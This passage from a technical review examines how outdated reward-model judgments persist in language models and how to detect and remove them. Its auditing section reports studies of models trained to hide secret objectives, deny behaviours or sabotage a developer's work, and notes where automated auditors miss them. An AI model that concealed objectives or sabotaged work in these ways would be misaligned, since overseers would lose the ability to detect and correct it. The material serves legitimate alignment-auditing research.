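One control run may not be enough. With one sampled choice on each of 200 prompts, a 14-point difference has a margin of error of about 9 points, which accounts only for sampling error. Dang and colleagues' students behaved very differently although only the random seed had changed. If a policy's preferences vary that much between runs, an auditor needs several runs with the old judgments and several without.

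### When the versions almost agree

Successive versions of a reward model usually agree on most pairs, which makes their effects hard to separate in the regression. If two predictors have correlation $\rho$, estimating either coefficient to a given precision takes $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times as much data as it would if they were uncorrelated. The table shows the effect for versions whose score gaps are jointly normal.

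| Pairs on which the versions agree | Correlation of their score gaps | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.71 | 2 times as much |
| 90% | 0.95 | 10 times as much |
| 95% | 0.99 | 41 times as much |

The regression can give weight to version 1 even if the policy never trained on its judgments, and more data doesn't fix this. If both versions measure the same underlying quality with independent errors of equal size, and the policy has learned that quality but not version 2's errors, the regression will give both versions equal weight. A control would show the same false coefficient, so the auditor should look at how much larger $b_1$ is in the policy than in the control.

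It helps to focus on the disagreement set, where the two versions favour opposite responses. But if the versions agree on 95% of pairs, the auditor must score about 2,000 pairs to find 100 disagreements, and many of those will be close calls that either version might have reversed by chance. It would be better to write pairs that differ mainly in the feature the revision targeted, such as the same four steps with and without a line of praise. This only works if the developer knows what the revision was supposed to change.

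### Recovering an objective from behaviour

If the old reward model is no longer available to score new responses, an auditor can try to infer a reward from the trained model's behavior. This is called inverse reinforcement learning.

Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, tried this on two small Pythia models they had trained to avoid toxic language. For each model, they fitted a new reward to pairs of outputs, one from before that training and one from after, so that the later output scored higher. The recovered rewards classified sentences as toxic or not with 84% accuracy for the 70-million-parameter model and 89% for the 410-million-parameter model. But the researchers chose pairs in which the earlier output was toxic and the later one was not, and an auditor of an unknown objective would not know to select pairs that way.

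Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, used a method that doesn't need the outputs sorted in this way. For each prompt, they mixed one response from the trained model with four from the original model, and fitted a reward $R$ to pick out the trained model's response:

$$P(i)=\frac{\exp R(x,y_i)}{\sum_{j}\exp R(x,y_j)}$$

The best possible $R$ equals $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a constant for each prompt, which is the quantity on the left of the regression. The method estimates it from samples alone, so an auditor doesn't need access to the model's probabilities. Beigi and colleagues tested it on policies trained with five known reward models. The rank correlation between the recovered and the true reward was 0.81 to 0.89, and the two agreed on 84% to 88% of pairs. The researchers then trained new policies on the recovered rewards. GPT-4 preferred the new policies' answers to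 the original policies' answers 46% to 49% of the time, which is close to an even split.

That accuracy is impressive for reconstructing one objective, but it may be too low to distinguish two versions of it. If two versions disagree on only 10% of pairs, a recovered reward that errs on 14% could match the wrong version as well as the right one. The auditor would have to compare the recovered reward with each version on the disagreement set, where it may be less accurate than average.

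Beigi and colleagues then split the recovered reward into features and looked for those that were unusually active in responses that exploited the reward model. A score based on these features separated exploiting responses from others with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.91, compared with 0.58 to 0.79 for simpler measures. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen exploiting response scores higher than a randomly chosen non-exploiting one, so 0.5 is chance. The method needs roughly 100 to 500 known examples of the fault, which the researchers acknowledge limits its use against unexpected faults.

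Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that several rewards can fit the same behaviour equally well, even with unlimited data. For example, doubling both the reward and $\beta$ doesn't change the closed-form policy with a KL penalty. Joselowitz and colleagues saw this problem in practice when they kept the reward from each of 60 training epochs. They found eight that classified about equally well but assigned quite different scores, some mainly penalising toxic sentences and others mainly rewarding harmless ones.

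Behavioural tests cannot distinguish a policy trained on mixed scores from different versions of a reward model from one trained on a single reward model with averaged scores, because both should produce the same policy. This is the most important limit when testing for stale judgments. A regression on version scores can show that a policy's preferences resemble a mixture, but only a control or the training records can show that old judgments produced it.

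In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) show the ambiguity by estimating a distribution of possible rewards. They add the data in rounds and check whether the distribution narrows. If it widens, the new evidence may conflict with the old, for example because the policy follows one objective on some prompts and another elsewhere. Their calculation treats the uncertainty about each feature as independent, which tends to understate the uncertainty when features occur together. An auditor could then be too confident about whether the objective rewards praise or only the friendly tone that usually comes with it.

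### Tracing a behaviour to its labels

With both the model and the data, a developer can ask which judgments caused a behaviour. Influence functions estimate this without retraining. They approximate how the loss on a small validation set would change if one training label counted slightly more. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, applied them to reward models:

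$$\mathcal{I}(d_i) = -\nabla L_{\mathrm{val}}^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(d_i)$$

The gradient on the right is the direction in which label $d_i$ moves the weights, $H$ is the curvature of the training loss at the current weights, and the gradient on the left converts the resulting shift into a change in validation loss. A positive value means the label makes the reward model worse on the validation set. $H$ is too large to compute for a language model, so Min and colleagues approximated it and compressed the gradients. For 100,000 labels, the compression took 11 hours and the influence estimates took another 92 seconds.

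In one experiment, researchers reversed some of 15,000 human labels to favour longer or more flattering responses. The validation sets contained pairs in which the better response was short, or helpful without flattery. Using influence scores to detect the reversed labels gave an AUC of 0.80 for length and 0.71 for flattery, while other scoring methods reached about 0.6.

The team also looked for errors in the original labels. Of the 100 labels with the most harmful influence in the length test, human reviewers judged 47 wrong, 38 correct and 15 too close to call. In a random sample of 100, they judged 13 wrong. Reviewing the labels flagged by the method therefore turned up more than three times as many errors as reviewing random ones, but deleting every flagged label would remove many correct ones.

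Another experiment by Min and colleagues more closely resembles the case of a revised objective. Two simulated annotators agreed on how correct, coherent, complex and wordy each response was, but weighted those qualities differently. One labelled about 8,200 training pairs, and the other, the expert, labelled 432. Min and colleagues used influence scores to adjust the first annotator's weights, which raised agreement between the two annotators' labels by 15.8%. Two methods based on similarity between examples lowered agreement.

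To look for stale judgments, a developer could use a disagreement set labelled by the current version as the validation set. About 50 pairs may be enough, since Min and colleagues still detected the biased labels with sets of that size. The pairs should resemble the training data, because the AUC for length fell to 0.62 when the validation set came from a different dataset. Min and colleagues tested only the reward model, so their results don't show which labels changed a policy trained on its scores.

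Influence scores estimate the effect of small changes to one label at a time, and the effect of removing thousands of old labels together may not equal the sum of those estimates. Retraining without the suspect data measures the joint effect directly. A reward model usually takes much less compute to retrain than a policy, so it makes sense to start there. The comparison has to hold the amount of data constant, as Wolf and colleagues did by drawing equally from every round. Another way is to remove the same number of randomly chosen labels in a second run.

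### Audits without a suspect

Unlike these tests, an audit for hidden objectives doesn't require the developer to suspect a particular version, or even a particular fault. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes an auditing game that Marks and colleagues ran in 2025, in which three of four human teams found a model's secret objective of exploiting its reward.

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an AI agent that played the same game using chat, interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data. The agent succeeded in 13% of attempts, and it often fixated on an early guess. Combining the findings of many parallel runs raised the success rate to 42%. The data search and the interpretability tools were essential to winning, so developers have a reason to keep old training data even after they stop using it. The agent's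 developers had used this game while building it, so it might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

Sheshadri and colleagues built a broader test with 56 models, each trained to show one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or opposition to AI regulation, and to deny it when asked. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and then made ten guesses. The audit counted as a success if any guess was right.

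| Models and tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| All models, ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| All models, best tool added | 58.0% |
| Easiest group of models, average over tools | 51.3% |
| Hardest group of models, average over tools | 22.2% |

The best tool had a second model write many opening passages, which the audited model continued as plain text outside the chat format. The easiest models to audit had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, while the hardest had learned it from example conversations and were then penalised for confessing. Reused answers from an older model are more like the example conversations than the documents. But ordinary stale judgments wouldn't train a model to conceal anything, and the agent found flattery reliably through chat alone.

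These success rates don't measure false alarms, because every model had something to find and the agent always made ten guesses. False alarms matter because one of the tools, which altered the models' internal activity to make them more honest, often led them to report faults they didn't have.

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a researcher working with an automated auditor could tell sabotaging models from clean ones. He had two hours to judge five models, three of which had learned to sabotage Anthropic's work, and he classified all five correctly. With so few models, though, the result is statistically compatible with a true detection rate as low as 37% or a false alarm rate as high as 78%. The automated auditor's summary and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs. It had flagged incriminating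 transcripts from the other two, but these were lost among about 2,100 transcripts per model. Averaging could also hide weak traces of an old reward model.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models for the strength of their planted behaviours before testing its method. A model qualified if it showed its behaviour on more than half of the relevant prompts and the researchers were 95% confident that it did so at least 20 points more often than the control, the original Qwen model. Seven qualified, and the method worked on all seven. The invented praise policy would have failed this screening because it was only 14 points above its control.

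*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) reports similarly clear signals in models trained to promote a fictional dessert, an obsolete theory of astronomy or a joke religion. Internal features linked to these objectives were on average 5 to 22 times as active in transcripts that expressed the objective as in matched controls. The researchers found the features by comparing the two sets of transcripts, so they had to know beforehand which prompts would elicit each objective.

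Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behaviours planted by narrow fine-tuning may be easier to find than ones that emerge diffusely. Behaviours left over from an outdated reward model would normally emerge diffusely, and none of these audits tested a model whose unwanted preference came from a real revision of its objective.

Tests based on known versions are also limited because the records may be incomplete. A dataset bought from another company, or a checkpoint inherited from an earlier team, may contain judgments made under a guideline that nobody kept, so the regression has no column for that version. An auditor could look at the pairs that the known versions explain worst and check whether the control fits them better. But if the control was trained on the same dataset or started from the same checkpoint, it has the same unrecorded preference, and the comparison will show no difference.

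## Trials of ways to remove old judgments

Removing an old preference can mean cleaning the data, correcting the model, or both. If the old judgments stay in the data, a model will learn from them again in the next training run, but cleaning the data doesn't change a model that has already trained on it. Developers have well-tested ways to clean data, most of which take few resources. There is less evidence on correcting models, and some of it suggests that further training can hide a behaviour without removing it.

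### Relabeling stored data

Relabeling is cheap when a reward model does it. A network performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it reads. Suppose the reward model has 7 billion parameters, and each prompt and response together come to 1,000 tokens. Scoring one million stored responses then takes

$$2 \times (7\times10^{9}) \times 10^{3} \times 10^{6} = 1.4\times10^{19}\ \text{operations}$$

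An A100, a data-centre chip from 2020, performs up to 312 trillion operations per second. At 40% of that speed, one chip would finish the rescoring in about 31 hours, which costs roughly $60 at $2 an hour. A reward model with 70 billion parameters would cost ten times as much. Training on a token takes about three times as many operations as scoring it, so rescoring with a reward model as large as the policy adds about a third to the computation for one pass of training.

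A judge that compares two responses and explains its choice costs more. Lee and colleagues calculated the cost at GPT-4's 2023 prices. They ran the judge twice for each label, swapping the order of the responses, because language models tend to favour one position. Each run used 830 input tokens and 61 output tokens, so a label cost about $0.06 and a million would cost $57,000. If the judge wrote 1,000 tokens of reasoning per run, a million labels would cost $170,000 at the same prices.

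Human labels cost more because someone has to read the text. Google's annotation service charged about $0.11 per 50 words, and a document with two summaries averaged 304 words, so each label would cost $0.67 and a million would cost $670,000. At 250 words a minute, the reading alone for a million labels would take one person about 20,000 hours, or ten years of full-time work. The estimate leaves out training the annotators, and asking three people to judge each pair would triple it. Cheaper models can lower the cost of AI labels, but they don't reduce the reading time that human labels require.

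A developer can save money by having a model relabel every pair and sending people only the pairs whose preference changes. If 20% change, the total falls to about $190,000. But people would never see the pairs on which the model wrongly agrees with the old label.

Relabeling can also introduce new errors. Lee and colleagues tested three sizes of Google's PaLM 2 on summaries and found that the largest agreed with human preferences 78.0% of the time and the smallest 62.7%. If 20% of the old labels were outdated and the rest matched current annotators, relabeling everything with the smallest model would raise the share of mismatches from 20% to 37%. Relabeling could still weaken an old preference even if it made the data less accurate overall, because scattered errors partly cancel out and outdated labels don't.

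Rescoring with version 2 of the reward model may not remove all of version 1's preferences if version 2 was trained on every label collected so far. A developer would therefore correct the preference labels first, then retrain the reward model on them, rescore the stored responses, and rebuild any pairs and selected answers that depend on the scores.

Sometimes part of the old score should stay because the old objective is still valid. *EnQuery* (2024) adapts a fully trained robot navigation policy to people's preferences by rescoring the steps in its existing replay buffer and training on them, without any new exploration. The new reward gives the learned preferences a weight of 0.06 and the original task reward 0.94, so that the robot still navigates properly.

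### Dropping or discounting old items

Deleting old labels takes almost no compute, and discounting them by age, as NS-DPO does, requires only a date for each label. Both methods discard useful information. If the current objective would reverse 15% of 100,000 old labels, deleting them all removes 85,000 correct labels along with the 15,000 wrong ones. With a trustworthy version 2 of the reward model, a developer could find most of the wrong labels for a few dollars.

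Deletion makes more sense just after a revision, when there are too few new labels to train a reliable version 2. The developer can limit the loss of data by removing only the items that the revision affects. For a revision against flattery, the developer would remove pairs that differ mainly in praise and could keep pairs that differ in correctness. But the filter has to cover the unwanted behaviour well. OpenAI's filter for creature words left equally playful responses in the data.

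### Scoring with a current judge

A developer can avoid stored scores by having a current judge score each response as the policy writes it. Lee and colleagues tried this in an early method called direct RLAIF. The judge rates each response from 1 to 10. The software averages the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each, and rescales the result to between −1 and 1. This method needs no preference labels or reward model, so a change to the judge's instructions takes effect with the next batch.

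To test the method, the researchers used the smallest PaLM 2 model either to score responses live or to label pairs for training a reward model. People preferred the live-scored policy's summaries to the SFT model's 74% of the time, compared with 68% for the policy trained with the reward model. In a direct comparison of the two policies, people preferred the live-scored one 60% of the time, or 56% after an adjustment for length. Lee and colleagues suggest that live scoring did better because a live judge doesn't lose accuracy as the policy's responses change, and because the policy learns from the judge's preferences directly instead of from a reward model that copies them imperfectly.

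The judge's instructions never changed during training, so the experiment doesn't show how quickly the influence of an old objective would fade. After a change, the policy's weights and value estimator would still contain what they had learned under the old instructions. Live scoring also requires a judge call for every new response, and a judge small enough to need little compute may also be the least accurate.

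A later system, *EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026), replaces the criteria as well as the scores. It trains a generator that writes several new rubrics for each prompt at every training step. A judge scores every response against every rubric, and the policy's reward is the average score. The generator gets a higher reward when its rubrics separate good responses from bad ones, cover different qualities, help the policy revise its answers, and resemble a reference rubric prepared in advance. Ding and colleagues report better results than with fixed rubrics or earlier methods of updating them.

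The generator's rubrics are discarded after each training step, but an old objective could still remain in the generator's weights and in the reference rubric. A developer who changed the aim would have to rewrite the reference rubric and give the generator time to adapt. Ding and colleagues also trained a version without a reference rubric, and it improved the policy too. Removing the reference rubric leaves no fixed text to go out of date, though it also leaves developers without a written standard they could edit to introduce a new aim.

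### Criteria that expire

Other systems from 2026 store written criteria, reuse them, and remove those that have stopped being useful. *ARBOR* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that answer questions by searching the web. A language model compares better and worse attempts at a question and drafts criteria about the search, such as whether the agent stopped once it had enough evidence. A draft enters the store only if its scores vary between attempts and correlate with whether the final answers are correct. Once enough drafts have accumulated, the language model combines them into criteria that apply to many questions.

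ARBOR repeats both tests whenever it uses a criterion. It removes the criterion if the scores barely vary for too many uses in a row, or if their correlation with correctness over all uses so far falls below a minimum. At each step it uses two criteria, the one with the highest correlation and one chosen in rotation from the next best, so that those also keep accumulating evidence. When the store is full, a new criterion replaces the one whose scores have varied least, provided the old one has been used enough for a fair test.

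*EvoRubric* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a different system despite its similar name, is used for tasks without a correct answer, such as medical advice and creative writing. The policy writes eight responses to a prompt and proposes four sets of additional criteria. A frozen copy of the original policy rejects criteria that contain mistakes, repeat existing ones or impose unsupported requirements. The system stores up to ten criteria per prompt and retests them on new responses when the prompt recurs. It removes a criterion once every response satisfies it, and drops the oldest when it runs out of space.

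In *AMARIS* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a language model decides how to change the rubric without using a numerical threshold. It reads analyses of current responses, summaries of recent training steps and records of earlier changes. The records let it check whether a similar change has already failed. It can then delete, merge, split, rewrite or reweight criteria.

All three papers compare their full system with one that has no memory:

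| System | Test | With memory | Without memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARBOR, 8-billion-parameter policy | Average accuracy on four question sets | 61.1 | 58.5 |
| EvoRubric, 8-billion-parameter policy | HealthBench, medical conversations | 45.1 | 42.3 |
| AMARIS, 7-billion-parameter policy | GPQA-Diamond, difficult science questions | 41.1 | 39.2 |

Keeping old criteria or records therefore helped in each case. But these comparisons switch off the whole memory, so they don't show how much of the benefit came from removing outdated criteria. One result from ARBOR suggests that outdated criteria do harm. Performance dropped when the researchers made the system wait for 32 drafts instead of 8 before combining them. They attribute the drop to criteria that described an earlier policy's behaviour by the time the system used them.

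Removing the frozen verifier, which checks the criteria, also hurt EvoRubric's results. Reviewers judged 39% of the stored criteria invalid without it and 5% with it, and the score on a second medical test fell from 53.8 to 47.8, below the untrained model's 49.3. However, a frozen verifier can't learn a new standard, so if the developer changed the aim, it might reject the criteria that expressed the change.

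The retirement rules in ARBOR and EvoRubric are mainly designed for criteria that no longer separate good responses from bad, so they may not catch criteria the developer has decided against. For example, a criterion that rewards opening with praise still distinguishes between responses as long as only some of them open that way, so neither system would remove it for lack of variation. ARBOR's correlation test could remove it, but only if praise went with wrong answers, and a long history would delay the decision. If the correlation had averaged 0.4 over 100 uses and then changed to −0.2, the overall average would take another 100 uses to fall to 0.1. After a change of aim, a developer would do better to delete such criteria directly.

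Removing a criterion also doesn't undo what the policy learned from it. EvoRubric removes a requirement because every response now meets it, and if the remaining criteria neither reward nor penalise that behaviour, the policy should keep meeting it. This is useful when the behaviour is still wanted, but if the aim has changed, the developer would need a new criterion that penalises the old behaviour.

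*EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests changes to the reward system before adopting them. After every five training steps, a language model looks for faults in the system, including how it scores and combines criteria, and proposes several revisions. The software scores stored responses with the current system and with each revision, using the current system's scores as a baseline. It adopts a revision only if it fixes the fault without disturbing scores that were already sound. A developer who deliberately changed the aim would first have to decide which of the old scores still count as sound.

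Frequent updates to the scoring criteria can slow training. AMARIS processes about 2.7 million tokens per training step to analyze and update its criteria. When scoring waited for each update, training took about 146 hours, 92% longer than with fixed criteria. When updates ran in the background, training took about 80 hours, 5% longer than with fixed criteria, but some responses were scored with criteria one version old. Results on the seven benchmarks differed by at most 0.4 points between the two methods, so using criteria that were one small revision out of date did little harm.

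### Generating data from a new specification

If a written specification defines the objective, a developer can discard the old examples and have a model produce new ones under the revised text. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model revises its own answers to fit written principles, and AI feedback supplies preference labels. Its reward model learned from a mixture of human and AI preferences, as Lee and colleagues note. A developer who rewrote the principles could therefore regenerate the AI labels, but the human labels would stay the same.

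Lee and colleagues had PaLM 2 label the same kind of summary data under two sets of instructions. In one, they simply asked which summary was better. In the other, they defined coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, and asked the model to reason before choosing. The detailed instructions raised agreement with human preferences only from 76.1% to 78.0%, yet people preferred the policy trained on the labels from those instructions 59% of the time, or 55% after an adjustment for length. This suggests that regenerating labels can change a policy noticeably, but the experiment compared only two policies and changed both the definitions and the reasoning.

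The model that writes the new data may also keep following its old training. *Alignment Inertia* (2026) proposes a way to test this in content moderation. The researchers first find the model's usual choices by asking it whether to remove or allow each item, without giving it any criteria. They then write a more permissive policy and a stricter one, and test the model only on items where the new policy requires something other than the model's usual choice.

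On these items, the model's usual choices disagree with the new policy. A developer could run the same test on the generator before producing a dataset, and on the trained model afterward. If the generator often fails the test, a larger dataset would only add more copies of the old choice.

The reasoning in new examples can also reflect old preferences, as it did for the honest programs in Azarbal and colleagues' experiment. A developer would have to check the reasoning as well as the answers, or generate the examples with a model that was never trained under the old objective.

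### Restarting or training further

Restarting from a checkpoint that predates the old objective removes its effects on the weights without the need to find them. This method worked best in the experiments of Wolf and colleagues, but the developer has to repeat all later training. Even in the small AMARIS experiment, a run took about 80 hours on four A100 chips, or 320 chip-hours, not counting the judges. That is about ten times the estimate for rescoring a million responses with a reward model of similar size.

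A comparison by Wu and colleagues bears on whether a restart is necessary. Two policies started from the same checkpoint and trained for the same length of time. The first trained while AMARIS repeatedly revised the criteria, and the second used only the final criteria. If the earlier versions had done lasting harm, the second policy should have done better. Instead, the first matched it or beat it by at most 0.4 points on each of the seven benchmarks.

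A restart would not have helped on these tests. But the revisions mostly corrected faults or raised standards without changing the general aim, and old stylistic habits might not show up in benchmark scores. A similar comparison would be more informative after the objective had been reversed, such as from rewarding praise to penalising it.

The alternative that takes less compute is to train the current model further on current judgments. This often changes visible behaviour, as Nie and colleagues found when they corrected responses in the wrong language, but the change may not be stable. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a tendency, called elasticity, for a fine-tuned model to return to its earlier behaviour after a small amount of opposing training.

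In one experiment, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 and Llama 3 models and saved three successive checkpoints. They then trained earlier checkpoints on responses written by later ones, and later checkpoints on responses written by earlier ones. Training later checkpoints on earlier responses gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons. They conclude that returning a model to its previous state is easier than moving it forward. The loss also depends on how predictable the target responses are, so part of the difference may come from the text and not from any tendency to return to the old state.

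In a second experiment, the researchers tested the return more directly. They trained Gemma and Llama 2 models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of positive film reviews or safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models trained on more positive or safe examples did better at first, but their scores fell faster and ended lower. Most of the fall came early, and then the scores levelled off. The initial fall was also faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

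Ji and colleagues explain this with a theorem about data compression. When a small new dataset disturbs a model, the amount by which the model's fit to each earlier dataset changes is inversely proportional to that dataset's size:

$$|\mathcal{D}_i|\,\Delta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mathcal{P}_{p_\theta}\,\|\,\mathcal{P}_{\mathcal{D}_i}) \approx \text{constant}$$

They compare this to two springs in series, where the weaker spring stretches more under the same force. If a developer trained on a million examples under version 1 and 10,000 to correct it, the correction would be about 100 times as easy to disturb, according to the formula.

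This may not apply to successive reward models. The theorem assumes that the data follow a particular statistical distribution and that the model fits all the datasets jointly, whereas developers usually train on them in sequence. The experiments also concern a return towards pretraining, not towards an earlier reward model. Such a return would remove version 1's habit of opening answers with praise if the base model rarely did so, but would restore the habit if the base model already favoured praise.

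*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) finds that the examples most likely to cause a return to earlier behavior are those with large gradients, for which the target differs most from the current model's prediction. A stale label that contradicts a corrected policy would produce a large gradient, so even a few left in a later dataset could have a large effect. But a current label that corrects a remaining fault would also produce one, so filtering by gradient alone could remove it too.

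### Hidden or deleted behaviour

Unlearning methods try to remove something a model has learned without retraining it from scratch. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model that behaves as if it had never learned something has really lost it. They trained a model with 100 million parameters on one billion tokens of English and one billion of Korean. They trained a second model of the same design on only the English, as an example of a model that had never learned Korean.

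The researchers then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's probabilities on both English and Korean text until the two models were almost indistinguishable. They trained a third model, starting from random weights, to copy the same probabilities. When they trained all three on Korean for 500 steps, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the other two, which improved at similar rates. The result was the same for arithmetic, where the researchers removed multiplication and division but kept addition and subtraction. Training the original model to match the outputs had hidden the unwanted ability without removing it, but a new model trained to copy those outputs did not acquire it.

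Practical unlearning methods don't have a perfect model to copy. Lee, Foote and colleagues tested three. The first, gradient difference, raises the loss on unwanted examples and lowers it on wanted ones:

$$\mathcal{L}=-L_{\text{forget}}+L_{\text{retain}}$$

Maximising entropy makes the model's predictions on unwanted examples as uncertain as possible. Another method pushes the model's internal activity on those examples in a random direction. Maximising entropy worked best for arithmetic, leaving the model with 80% accuracy on the wanted problems and 1.3% on the unwanted ones. In tests that retrained models on the removed material for 40 and 500 steps, gradient difference and maximising entropy lost their effect quickly. Methods designed to resist retraining also weakened considerably under the stronger attacks.

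Distilling the suppressed model into a randomly initialised one slowed the return considerably, in some cases almost to the rate of a model that had never seen the material. To reduce the cost, the researchers developed a version that only partly destroys the old weights:

$$\theta_{\text{new start}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}}+\alpha\beta N$$

Here $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its strength, and $\alpha$ controls how much of the old network remains. The damaged model is then trained to copy the suppressed one until it recovers at least 95% of the suppressed model's performance on the wanted material, or has gone through the pretraining data once. Larger values of $\alpha$ gave more resistance and took more compute. Values as low as 0.2 helped with language, but arithmetic needed at least 0.55. At its strongest, the method matched a model retrained on perfectly filtered data,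 using 60% to 80% of the compute and labels for 0.01% of the pretraining data.

The results were less clear when the researchers tried to remove hazardous knowledge about biology and cyberattacks from Gemma 2, an existing model with 2 billion parameters. The knowledge returned more slowly, but scores on a test of general knowledge fell by 4.88% on average, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. The researchers suspect they distilled for too short a time, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining.

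Removing a preference differs from removing an ability such as reading Korean, because a model can fail at Korean but has to begin every answer somehow. Gradient difference would keep lowering the probability of opening with praise, even below the level that the new objective would produce. A better target would be the behaviour of a control trained only on current judgments, but a developer who can train that control could use it instead of the old model. Distillation is more attractive when an old preference dates from pretraining, because restarting post-training wouldn't remove it.

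In the experiments on subliminal learning, distillation passed on a teacher's traits, but in these trials it did not pass on hidden abilities. The starting weights may partly explain the difference, since the most resistant students in these trials began with random ones. A student that starts from the same base model as its teacher might therefore give less protection. Even a student with new weights can copy any preference that appears in the teacher's outputs, so a developer would have to correct the teacher first.

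Retraining can also test whether a corrected policy retains traces of old judgments. A developer could train the corrected policy and a control on the same small set of old judgments and measure how quickly each adopts the old preference. If they behave alike at first but the corrected policy changes much faster, something from the earlier training probably remains in its weights. This matters most if the model will be trained further, either as the starting point for a new version or in a customer's fine-tuning. Without further training, the hidden preference may never affect the model's answers, although ordinary tests can't cover every prompt.

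### Reasons to keep old judgments

The simplest reason to keep old human labels is that replacing them is expensive. At Google's 2023 prices, repeating the 1.4 million comparisons that Meta's annotators made for Llama 2 would cost about $940,000. If the current objective would reverse only a tenth of those judgments, most of that money would be spent on collecting the same answers again.

Old data also cover situations that a new batch may miss. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 involves a particular medical emergency. A million old comparisons would contain about 100 examples, but a new batch of 20,000 would contain about two. If deleting the old comparisons made the model worse at handling this emergency, its average score over all prompts would hardly change. Before deleting old items, a developer could count how many examples of each rare situation would remain.

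Discarding old data can also make a model lose skills, as Meta found with rhyming. To restore such a skill, a developer needs the old answers but not necessarily their old scores, so relabeling the answers can often preserve the skill without the influence of outdated judgments.

The table lists each place where an old judgment can remain, along with the most practical remedy, its cost, and what the remedy fails to remove. The dollar figures use the assumptions and 2023 prices above.

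| Where the judgment survives | Remedy | Cost | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay buffer or cached scores | Rescore with the current reward model | About $60 per million responses with 7 billion parameters | Old responses, and any errors in the current reward model |
| Preference labels from an AI judge | Relabel under the current instructions | About $57,000 per million pairs | The judge's own biases |
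| Human preference labels | Have people relabel the pairs that a model flags | About $190,000 per million pairs if it flags 20% | Wrong labels that the model missed |
| Selected answers for SFT | Rescore them, drop those that fail, and write replacements | Low for scoring, higher for new answers | Unwanted reasoning or hidden traits in the answers that pass |
| Old reward models still in use | Retire them and train a new one on corrected labels | One reward-model training run | Habits the policy has already learned |
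| Stored criteria | Test them regularly, and delete abandoned ones by hand | About 5% more training time in AMARIS, plus judge calls | Behaviour that the criteria taught |
| Older model used as a teacher | Correct it first, then distil into new weights | 60% to 80% of retraining in small models | Any preference still visible in its outputs |
| Value estimator | Refit or restart it under the current reward | A short period of extra training | Effects of earlier biased updates on the policy |
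| Starting checkpoint or reference model | Return to a checkpoint from before the old objective | All later training again | Old judgments in the data, and the base model's own preferences |
| Current policy | Train further on current judgments | Usually less than a restart | Behaviour that later training may bring back |
| Earlier replies inside prompts | Edit them or collect new conversations | Editing software or new data collection | Style that the edits miss |
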